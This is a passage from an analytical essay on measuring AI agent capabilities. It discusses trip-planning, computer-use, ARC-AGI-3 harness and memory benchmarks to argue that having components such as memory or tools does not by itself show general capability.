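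In one set of hard trips that is particularly relevant to planning, the customer asks for things that can't all be done and later withdraws some of them. The agent has to recognize that the full request is impossible and then rebuild the plan. No model passed any of these trips by the strict rule, and the best loose score was 18%.

The models' overall loose scores ranged from 0% to 45%. GPT-5.2 scored only 13.3% with its thinking off. Shen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on this kind of task. It went from passing no easy trips to passing 49% by the loose rule and 21% by the strict one. The tools stayed the same in each comparison while the results changed a great deal, as we would expect if the argument against component definitions is right.

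The models also did worse when the customer gave the requirements gradually. Accuracy on constraints that affect the whole itinerary, such as opening hours and the order of visits, was about 10 percentage points higher when the customer stated everything at the start. On the two hardest sets of trips, the gap in loose scores was more than 20 points. For local details, such as a hotel's cancellation policy, a longer conversation did little harm, and feedback could help. This suggests that the models have less trouble making a plan than keeping it consistent while changing it.

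Shen and colleagues tested models from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better. A failed trip plan might also result from forgetting a requirement or misusing a tool rather than poor planning. And a model that plans holidays badly could still plan a software project well.

More recent tests cover parts of planning that TRIP-Bench doesn't. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires itineraries specified to the minute and then disrupts them, so that the agent has to replan. A language model simulates the traveller's experience, including fatigue. Tests of 18 models found a consistent shortfall in the quality of the trips. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) requires agents to infer travellers' preferences from their past behaviour. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) includes requests that no plan can satisfy, where the right response is to say so. An agent that always produces an itinerary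 would fail those requests even though it has a working planner.

### Tools: having them and combining them

An agent with ten tools may be no better than an agent with one. Upreti and colleagues propose a simple way to find out. Let the agent attempt a set of tasks with all its tools, and then with each tool alone. If P(all) is its success rate with everything and P(best) is its rate with the most useful single tool, the relative gain is

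(P(all) − P(best)) / P(best)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent solves 40% of the tasks with only a search engine and 50% with only a code interpreter. If it also solves 50% with both, the gain is zero, because the search engine has added nothing. If it solves 65% with both, the gain is 0.3. The comparison is with the best single tool because almost any tool looks useful compared with having none.

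A test of coordination must also use tasks that each require information from more than one tool, as Upreti and colleagues specify. If half the tasks needed only a search and the other half needed only code, an agent that picked the right tool each time would easily beat any single tool without ever combining two.

Lassiter and Bent describe a different measure, the Tool Dexterity Index, which scores individual decisions. It gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and subtracts half a point for ignoring a better tool. It then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent with ten opportunities that chooses well six times, misuses a tool twice and overlooks a better one twice would score (6 − 2 − 1) / 10 = 0.3. An agent with every tool on the market could still score below zero. The weakness of the index is that somebody has to judge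 which use was best.

The main evidence on tool use comes from tests of agents that operate a computer, rather than from either of these measures. The most demanding of these tests with detailed published results is XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks in office programs, design software and replicas of websites such as email and banking. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim, which requires the agent to read the rules, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges, recover an employee's details from an old report and deal with a new email that arrives partway through.

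*OSWorld 2.0* uses two scoring rules, and it is easy to confuse them. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 depending on how many it satisfies and how much they count. The *partial* score is the average over all tasks. The *binary* score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent gets the full 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

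Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that did nine-tenths of every task and finished none would score 90 if partial work earned credit and 0 if only finished tasks counted. The partial score might matter more to someone who wants a draft to correct, but someone who wants to delegate an expense claim without checking the result needs the binary score.

The benchmark's creators got their best result from Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72. Later models have done better, but the published figures don't all use the same rule or the same tasks:

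| Model | Tasks | Binary | Partial | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All 108 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently all 108 | 27.3% | 62.7% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Offline subset | Not given | 65.7% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Offline subset | Not given | 70.2% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Offline subset | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

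The last three rows are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and cover only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 such tasks. The full-set result for GPT-5.6 Sol, as listed by Steel.dev, is from a run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark.

The 20.6% and 72.6% scores don't show that agents became more than three times as good in a few months, because the first is a binary score on the full set and the second is a partial score on a subset. The partial scores do show improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's binary score suggests that newer models also finish more tasks. But in that run Sol completed barely a quarter of the tasks while earning almost two-thirds of the available credit, so an agent could have a partial score above 70% and still leave many tasks unfinished. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the binary score in its chart,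 while OpenAI's announcement gives only the partial score.

None of these figures includes the newest models. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company says the new model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a different test of professional work that also gives partial credit.

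Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both operated the computer through Anthropic's own tool, one action at a time, with the same 500-step limit and their highest thinking setting. A list of components would not distinguish between them, yet Opus completed 18.5% of the tasks and Sonnet 8.3%.

The agents' failures also fit the distinction between having a part and using it. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the contents of a spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another program. Both agents had access to the information and tools they needed.

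In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, agents could often work either by clicking on the screen or by writing code. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote code, and Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally. MiniMax M3, which wavered more between the two methods, scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 19% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for Opus 4.7. Having both methods available seems to have helped MiniMax M3 little. But it is also a generally weaker model, and *OSWorld 2.0* warns against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

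They also found that every agent they analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but carried on with the same plan. This is evidence about planning as well as tool use, and it is close to the failure that the perturbation for adaptive interaction is meant to detect.

*OSWorld 2.0* doesn't compare using all tools with using the best single one, but it would be a good place to try it. The harness in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) already lets a model use both the screen and typed commands on these tasks, so an evaluator could run the same model with the screen only, with commands only and with both. Until someone does, a high score shows that an agent can get work done, but not how much it gained from combining its tools.

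Scoring intermediate steps can also help. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7%, against 83.4% on the original, easier OSWorld. The two scores are hard to compare because the grading differs, but the subgoals let evaluators distinguish an agent that clicks in the wrong place from one that wastes time on irrelevant actions. Tests are also getting broader. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a November benchmark that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and reports that agents are still well behind people on long tasks.

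### The best defence of the parts

The best reply is that a general system needs these parts, even if they aren't enough, and that adding them makes systems more capable. Seth Herd argues for something like this in his 2024 essay *Real AGI*. He has studied how the brain carries out complex thinking for more than two decades, and he believes that human abilities come from several systems working together. He proposes reserving the term "real AGI" for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning".

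Herd observes that people can think about anything with some success, including their own thinking. He argues that a fully general system therefore needs reflection, which lets it organize its reasoning. It must also keep learning, because it will meet subjects that were not in its training data, and it almost certainly needs to pursue goals of its own accord to gather new information. He also thinks that these capacities strengthen each other. A system can remember a result it worked out slowly, and a strategy it has learned can make its later reasoning faster.

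Herd thinks adding the missing capacities to a language model is easy compared with building the model, and "almost guaranteed to add useful (but dangerous) capabilities". He doesn't measure the gains, and several commenters on the essay doubt that the work is so easy. One thinks the connections between subsystems will have to be learned, because people are bad at designing them by hand. Herd concedes that the two projects he worked on to join such systems were "a nightmare", but replies that language models make this easier, because a model with some general intelligence can handle much of the coordination itself.

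Experiments give some support to his claim about performance. Besides the ReAct results described earlier, GPT-5.2's loose score on TRIP-Bench more than tripled when its thinking was on. Even a small change to a harness can matter. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could send several actions at once, up from 13.9%, though this was only about five more tasks and its partial score hardly changed.

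The component definition still fails even if better memory, planning and tools will make AI more capable. Herd may well be right that they will, and anyone worried about dangerous AI has reason to watch for them. Every car needs an engine, and a bigger engine usually makes a car faster, but knowing that a car has an engine doesn't tell you how fast it is. Similarly, if memory, planning and tools are necessary, their absence rules a system out, but their presence multiplies the odds by only 1.05.

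Herd's own list also consists of capacities. He requires a system to learn, which takes more than a place to store notes. He counts at least four kinds of learning in humans and credits language-model agents with "one and a fraction". In a footnote, he calls storing text as vectors a poor version of the human ability to remember particular events. An agent with a vector store would therefore meet the component definition but not his.

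His essay leaves open how much each addition contributes. To find out, an experimenter has to change one part of an agent, such as its memory, while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

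## One benchmark run with two kinds of memory

In 2026, OpenAI and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation each ran an experiment that changed a model's memory but kept the model and the tasks the same. The tasks were the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the foundation released in March. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high with one kind of memory as with another, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from about 63% to nearly 100%.

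### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one game in which the player can "rewind", which creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path and can hold a switch open.

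According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Chollet designed the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

ARC Prize tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once and without preparation, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, although many testers failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which counts 458 participants, reports that all ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14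 solved another.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and reserves the last 55 for a competition. Scores on the public and semi-private games come from different tests, and it isn't clear which set is harder. The paper describes the public games as "materially easier", but in its current testing policy ARC Prize describes them as harder and expects lower scores on them. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the semi-private ones (7.8%).

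### Scoring one level

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the system took, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32. The paper's explanation and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 1.15 as the maximum, so the version above is probably the intended one.

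Suppose, with invented numbers, that five testers finish the fourth level of a six-level game in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 70 actions. The baseline is the median, 30. A system that takes 40 actions scores

(30 / 40)² = 0.5625

or about 56%. If it takes 60 actions, it scores 25%. If it takes only 20, the square is 2.25, and the cap reduces this to 1.15.

Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. The six weights add up to 21, so a score of 56.25% on level 4 adds 56.25 × 4/21, or about 11 percentage points, to the game score. A system that finishes the first four levels and then gets stuck can't score more than 10/21, or 48%, however well it played those four. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

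Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can think for any length of time, or write a program to search for a solution, without lowering its score.

Squaring penalizes inefficient play heavily. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1% for the level, though ARC Prize normally stops a run after five times the baseline. The forum user momom2 complains that this makes the benchmark nearly a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches good human players. The complaint is a reasonable warning against reading a score of 0.5% as half a percent of human ability, but the early models did fail to understand the games. In the 160 recorded games reviewed in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models often saw what a single key did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook a new game for Tetris or Breakout.

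### What the official harness discarded

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped solve open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. It looked at how the official harness handled the model's memory and reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Sol writes private reasoning before it gives an answer. The official harness deleted that reasoning after every action but kept the model's earlier moves and any brief notes it had written beside them. Suppose Sol had worked out in its private reasoning that the blue block was a key and that red tiles took away a life, and then replied only with its next move. On the following turn, it would have seen the move and the new grid, but it would have had to work out again what the block and tiles did.

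The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the conversation can hold about 42 grids. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, the model would lose access to its first experiments long before the end.

OpenAI built another harness that kept the private reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages. OpenAI uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text and spent less time thinking before each move. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

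The company has an interest in this result, since it sells the interface that provides the two settings and recommends it to developers in the same article. It reports that keeping the reasoning raised the score and that compaction then raised it further, but it publishes a score only for the two together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. Still, both runs used the same model and games, which makes this much better evidence about memory than a comparison between two companies' agents.

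### Astra at six levels of effort

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran its own comparison on the semi-private games, using two harnesses. In the *Standard* harness, the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compacted long conversations.

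ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

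The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is within a row. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, with runs costing roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with roughly $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, except that Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so this exception may be chance. In the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

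The bottom row also makes it harder to attribute the gap to preserved reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", there should be no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. The "none" setting may leave some reasoning on. Otherwise, most of the gain in that row must have come from compaction or another difference in how the two harnesses keep the conversation. Neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives a separate score for each change.

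In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it excludes those who gave up or ran out of time.

Astra took good notes in the Standard harness. ARC Prize noticed that it invented a compact shorthand for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", records a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. A large gap remained despite the notes, which suggests that a model can't always tell what it will need later, or that writing everything down after each move is hard even for a strong model.

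### The kind of memory and the model

Both harnesses gave Astra memory, so a list of components would have the same entry for each. Having memory therefore can't explain a difference of 36 points or more. The content and form of what the system kept evidently mattered a great deal.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox and colleagues at Duke University gave GPT-5.5 ordinary coding tools and ran it on the public games, with at most 500 actions per game. In one version, the model kept its own notes in files. In the other, the harness also recorded every move and the resulting grid in a log that the model could search. Over five runs, the model averaged 24.0% with only its own notes and 41.2% with the full log.

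They then deleted all the model's own files after every call. This lowered the score by about four points without the log but only half a point with it, so the full log made the files almost unnecessary.

Even with everything stored, the score depended on the model's tools. When the model could only open the log, it scored 23.1%. A text-search tool raised this to 27.2%, and the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. Some of the gain from Python may come from simulating the game and planning moves rather than from searching the log. In one maze game with two blocks to steer, the model wrote its own simulation and searched it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. The log made little difference in games where the current grid shows nearly everything the player needs.

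Scores also varied by model. In the Standard harness, on the semi-private games, they ranged from 0.1% for an early version of Grok 4.20 to 62.7% for Astra. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 30.2%. However, ARC Prize changed the instructions partway through. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* links to a revised prompt with an explicit invitation to carry information forward. The change might explain a little of the improvement over the earliest models, but in July Grok 4.5 still scored only 0.3% and Sol scored 7.8%.

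Better memory may also help a better model more, because a stored record is useful only if the system draws the right conclusions from it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleports the active character. It carried that assumption into the second level, which required it to push objects of the right shape, and never recovered. A harness that stored the assumption perfectly would have preserved the mistake.

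A full test of this idea needs two models, each run with both harnesses on the same games. ARC Prize lists only the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, so no Sol score is comparable with Astra's 99.9%. News reports, including TNW's, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% anyway. TNW later corrected its comparison to the like-for-like figures of 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

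### Does the score belong to the model or the system?

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is the fairest way to compare models because each one gets the same simple interface. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that the harness took away its models' access to their earlier reasoning. It says the models learned to work with that reasoning available, and that customers use them that way.

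ARC Prize distrusts harnesses because of an early experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. With a harness from the Duke group, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness. A good score could evidently reflect how well a person's strategy happened to fit a particular game.

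In the extreme case, a harness can replay human solutions. ARC Prize released one to demonstrate this, and the paper reports that it scores 100% on the public games. Calling that system intelligent would be absurd, so anyone who wants to credit a whole system with intelligence needs a rule about which parts it may include.

A sensible rule is to exclude parts built for the test. Noqta reports that Chollet applies roughly this rule, rejecting harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and accepting general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter is acceptable under this rule because it contains no strategies for the games and developers can use its features for other work. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in companies' products.

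The comparison with people also favours OpenAI. Human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after every move gives it a handicap they didn't have. When the question is whether a model is AGI, it seems right to judge it together with its general-purpose memory, since that is what people will use. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, though it may penalize a model trained to leave its reasoning out of its visible notes.

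The case is different when a system can also run code. ARC Prize tried Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. Nobody supplied those programs, so it makes sense to credit Astra with them. But the human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad, and ARC Prize treats the run as a result for the model and its tools together. Its account includes no score for the run.

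### Perfect scores on the public games

Several companies and research groups now claim nearly perfect scores with their own harnesses. In a typical example, Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%.

The two numbers almost certainly come from different games, so comparing them doesn't show that the harness added 70 points. Strands mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, while 30.16% is ARC Prize's result on the 55 semi-private games. Strands's code also uses the design of PRO-LONG, which the Duke group developed with access to the public games. Strands has published the code, so others can check the claim, but for now it is a vendor's claim about its own product.

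ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other public-set results, which the developers report themselves. A harness called Tycho scored 100%. OpenClaw, an agent that ARC Prize adapted for the games and gave memory and code tools, scored 5.2%. The two systems have the same broad components but very different results, though part of the difference may come from better models, since the leaderboard doesn't list which models they used.

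The top scores in ARC Prize's own newest results are also at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, from November 2026, at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Some new models score far lower. Inkling 2 Small, also from November, has 2.55%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October, has 0.42%.

The list gives one figure per model without naming the harness. Its entry for GPT-6 is 99.95%, which fits Astra's result with the Provider Adapter rather than the 62.7% it scored in the Standard harness. The other figures near 100% may well come from provider adapters too. If so, they don't show whether the newest models can solve the games with only their own notes.

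### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. When it published its human results, it pointed to the gap between people and AI and wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra has since closed that gap in actions per level, so the dataset is no longer proof that we lack AGI.

ARC Prize now gives other reasons for not calling the result AGI. It says it made clear from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed goals and consistent rules, unlike most of the real world. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had saturated the benchmark. That is true with the Provider Adapter, but it is a much smaller claim than saying Astra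 can learn any human skill.

These are good reasons. People also learn to drive, handle a difficult customer or run a household, and 135 puzzle games are a tiny sample of such skills. Measuring efficiency by the number of actions also leaves out how much money a run costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

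A sceptic could still object that ARC Prize will always find another reason not to declare AGI. The paper calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target", and the foundation is already planning harder tests. Moving the target whenever a system reaches it is a sensible way to direct research, but it can't settle whether AGI has arrived.

The games also don't test most of what people ordinarily mean by memory. In the Standard harness, a model's notes only have to last until the end of one game, and nothing it learned has to be available or still correct a week later.

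## Persistent state: keeping and correcting what was learned

*Persistent state* is information that a system keeps across tasks and sessions, corrects when the facts change, and acts on later without a reminder. For example, an agent that manages a client's account has to remember things for much longer than a puzzle game lasts. If the client moves house, the agent also has to stop using the old address.

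The memory criterion that Upreti and colleagues propose also covers recalling facts, updating them and noticing contradictions. Persistent state further requires the system to act on the facts it has stored. An agent might correctly answer "Where does the client live?" and still print an old address on a parcel.

### Three addresses in three weeks

Suppose a law firm's agent handles the post for a client, Ms Okafor. In the first week she gives her address as 12 Mill Lane. In the second, she mentions in an email about a bill that the electricity is finally working in her new flat at 40 Harbour Street. In the third, she writes that the flat has flooded and she has taken a place at 7 Station Road for the rest of the year. That Friday a lawyer tells the agent, "Send Ms Okafor the signed contract." The agent should send it to Station Road, although nobody has told it to check for a change of address.

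Agents have four main ways to carry an address from one week to the next:

| Mechanism | What the system writes | When it reads this back | How the contract could go astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context window | Every email in full | Each time the model runs | The model picks an earlier address, or the latest email no longer fits |
| Retrieval from a store | Separate notes or extracts | When a search finds them | The search returns Mill Lane and misses Station Road |
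| Notes the agent edits | A short file of current facts | Usually at the start of a task | The agent never recorded the move, or spoiled the note while rewriting it |
| Changes to the weights | Small adjustments to the model's numbers | Automatically, each time the model runs | The old address survives the training, or the training harms something else |

With all three emails in its context, a strong model would probably send the contract to the right place, but the risk of a mistake grows with the number of changes. *Unable to Forget* (2025) finds that when a value has changed only a few times, models that answer wrongly tend to give one of the values just before the current one, but after many changes they give much older values. In all 39 models covered by *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old values interfered with recalling new ones more than the other way round, the reverse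 of the usual finding in people. More than 97% of the wrong answers came with no sign of doubt, so the lawyer would probably have no warning.

A vector store has a different problem, because the similarity score q · v ignores dates. Suppose the harness searches for "Okafor address". The scores, again invented, are 0.83 for the email that gives her address as Mill Lane, 0.71 for the electricity email and 0.64 for the flood email. If the harness returns only the top two, the model never receives the flood email, which mentions Station Road. Returning all three helps only if the model identifies the latest email and uses it.

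*EvoMemState* (2026) separates these two failures with the example of a user who used to enjoy hiking, later came to prefer beaches, and now has an injured knee. A search for holiday preferences may return only the fact about hiking, which is a failure to retrieve. If the agent has all three facts in its context and still recommends a mountain hike, it has failed to use its memory.

An agent that edits its own notes can replace the old address with the new one. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) argues that a system should instead keep the old fact and mark it as superseded. The firm might need the old address if someone later asks where it sent a letter in the first week. Roynard also objects to memory systems that let facts fade with time. One such system gives general facts a half-life of 69 days, so after 138 days an address that is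 still correct would count for a quarter as much.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's notes become less useful as it keeps condensing its experience into them, even when all of that experience was good. Keeping the raw records worked about as well as condensing them into lessons.

### Tests in which the facts change

Early memory tests mostly checked whether a system could find a fact again. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, calculate that 94% of the questions in LoCoMo, a popular test from 2024, need evidence from no more than two earlier sessions. LoCoMo includes no updates or deletions, but other tests do. According to *Harness the Memory* (2026), LongMemEval tests whether a system can give the current value of facts that have changed, and MemoryAgentBench tests whether it can give the newer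 of two contradictory versions of a fact.

Systems do badly on such questions when the history is very long. In results that Roynard cites from BEAM, a test with up to 10 million tokens of conversation, every system scored below 0.05 out of 1 on resolving contradictions and between 0.26 and 0.39 on updated facts. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) goes past 100 million tokens, using the histories of agents working on the web.

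In most of these tests, agents only answer questions, but the law firm needs a parcel delivered. The closest match to Ms Okafor's case is MERIT. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) uses it to test agents on jobs in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In an early session, a simulated user states a fact, such as a new address or an agreed refund, and forbids the agent to act on it yet. In the hardest version, a later session changes the fact. The agent then gets a job that requires the latest value, and it passes only if its actions in that session produce the right result. Software checks that the agent can't find the answer in the request or through its tools, and agents without memory scored zero on these jobs.

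With GPT-4.1 mini, success on the changed facts depended heavily on the kind of memory:

| Memory | Success across the three kinds of work |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 95–100% |
| Vector search | 35–70% |
| A summary the model rewrites each session | 70–100% |
| A store that overwrites old facts | 75–100% |
| The overwriting store plus vector search | 50–80% |

Vector search did poorly because it returned old and new values together without indicating which was current. Adding vector search to the overwriting store brought the old values back and made that store worse. Full transcripts worked well over these short histories, but on the simplest customer-support jobs they cost almost twice as much per session as the overwriting store.

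Even when the search returned the latest value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a human check found that the scoring missed some cases where the agent used the value in a different format. GPT-4.1 mini is an old, small model, but Mishra and Mishra report that vector search was also erratic with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and that a brief check with the newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern.

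Ms Okafor never announced her first move; she only mentioned the electricity. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test this kind of change with 400 scenarios in which a later remark silently makes an earlier one out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The system then faces three requests:

- whether the user still cycles to work;
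- a maintenance plan for the bike, on the assumption that they do;
- a commute plan for the week, with no mention of the bike or the leg.

The last request comes closest to requiring a system to act without a reminder. The best model scored 55.2% across all three kinds of request, and systems often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to act on it.

Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the system is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might be on holiday, so a careful assistant would ask whether they have moved. Old facts can also affect an answer in milder ways. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that correctly recommends resources on Indian classical music but still ties them to the user's former interest in Pacific Island rhythms.

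Uddin and colleagues look at longer periods. Their benchmark, Memora, simulates an assistant's conversations with ten people over a week, a month or a quarter. The quarterly version averages almost 2,000 sessions per person, and more than a third of the changes to memory are updates or deletions. The score for each question is

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

Here P is the fraction of the required current facts that appear in the answer, F is the fraction of the outdated facts that the answer leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of current and outdated facts. Suppose an agent answers a question about Ms Okafor by listing all three of her addresses. The answer includes the current address, so P = 1, but it also includes both old ones, so F = 0. Two of the three addresses are outdated, so λ = 2/3. The score is 1/3, whereas a test that checked only for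 the right address would give full marks. Even 1/3 is too high if someone needs the answer to send a parcel, because the list doesn't show which address is current.

Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems, all with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. A-Mem was the best at remembering over a week, scoring 72 out of 100, but it scored 41 over a quarter. On questions that required combining facts, such as how much of a budget was left, no system scored above 11 in the quarterly version. The penalty for outdated facts grew as the memory systems' histories got longer. It shrank for models that read the conversations directly, but only because long histories no longer fitted in their context windows. In a sample of 25 bad recommendations, 16 relied on information the agent should have discarded. GPT-4o mini was an old model by 2026, and a stronger one might make better use of the same stored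 information.

Developers are trying to make agents use the facts they have stored. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a checker that lists the assumptions behind a draft answer and marks each one valid, stale or unknown. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model monitors the agent at every step and can insert a reminder. The agent would still count as acting without a reminder if the second model is part of the system, because the rule is meant to stop the user or the tester from doing the remembering.

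### Learning in the weights after release

A system can also keep training after release. For Ms Okafor, it would adjust the model's weights until the model tends to produce "7 Station Road" when her address comes up. The model then doesn't need to search for the address, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts as an advantage of this method. But the memory is harder to write and correct. Training spreads the information over many weights, so a developer can't easily find it again, and a successful change to one fact can damage unrelated abilities. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that nobody can delete a fact from the weights the way they can delete a row from a database. This would be a problem for a law firm that had to erase a client's details.

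Training a model after release can also undo its approval, because the test reports, security reviews and sometimes outside sign-off accumulated since release all apply to one particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) considers losing this certification a more serious drawback of continual learning than computing time.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and the University of California San Diego, reports the most direct comparison of the two approaches. The researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code repository, using one set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and fixing queries to one database. In each setting, the tasks arrived one after another, and the model made 16 scored attempts at each task before it could learn from it. Any improvement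 therefore came from earlier tasks.

| What the model could change | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 27.1% |
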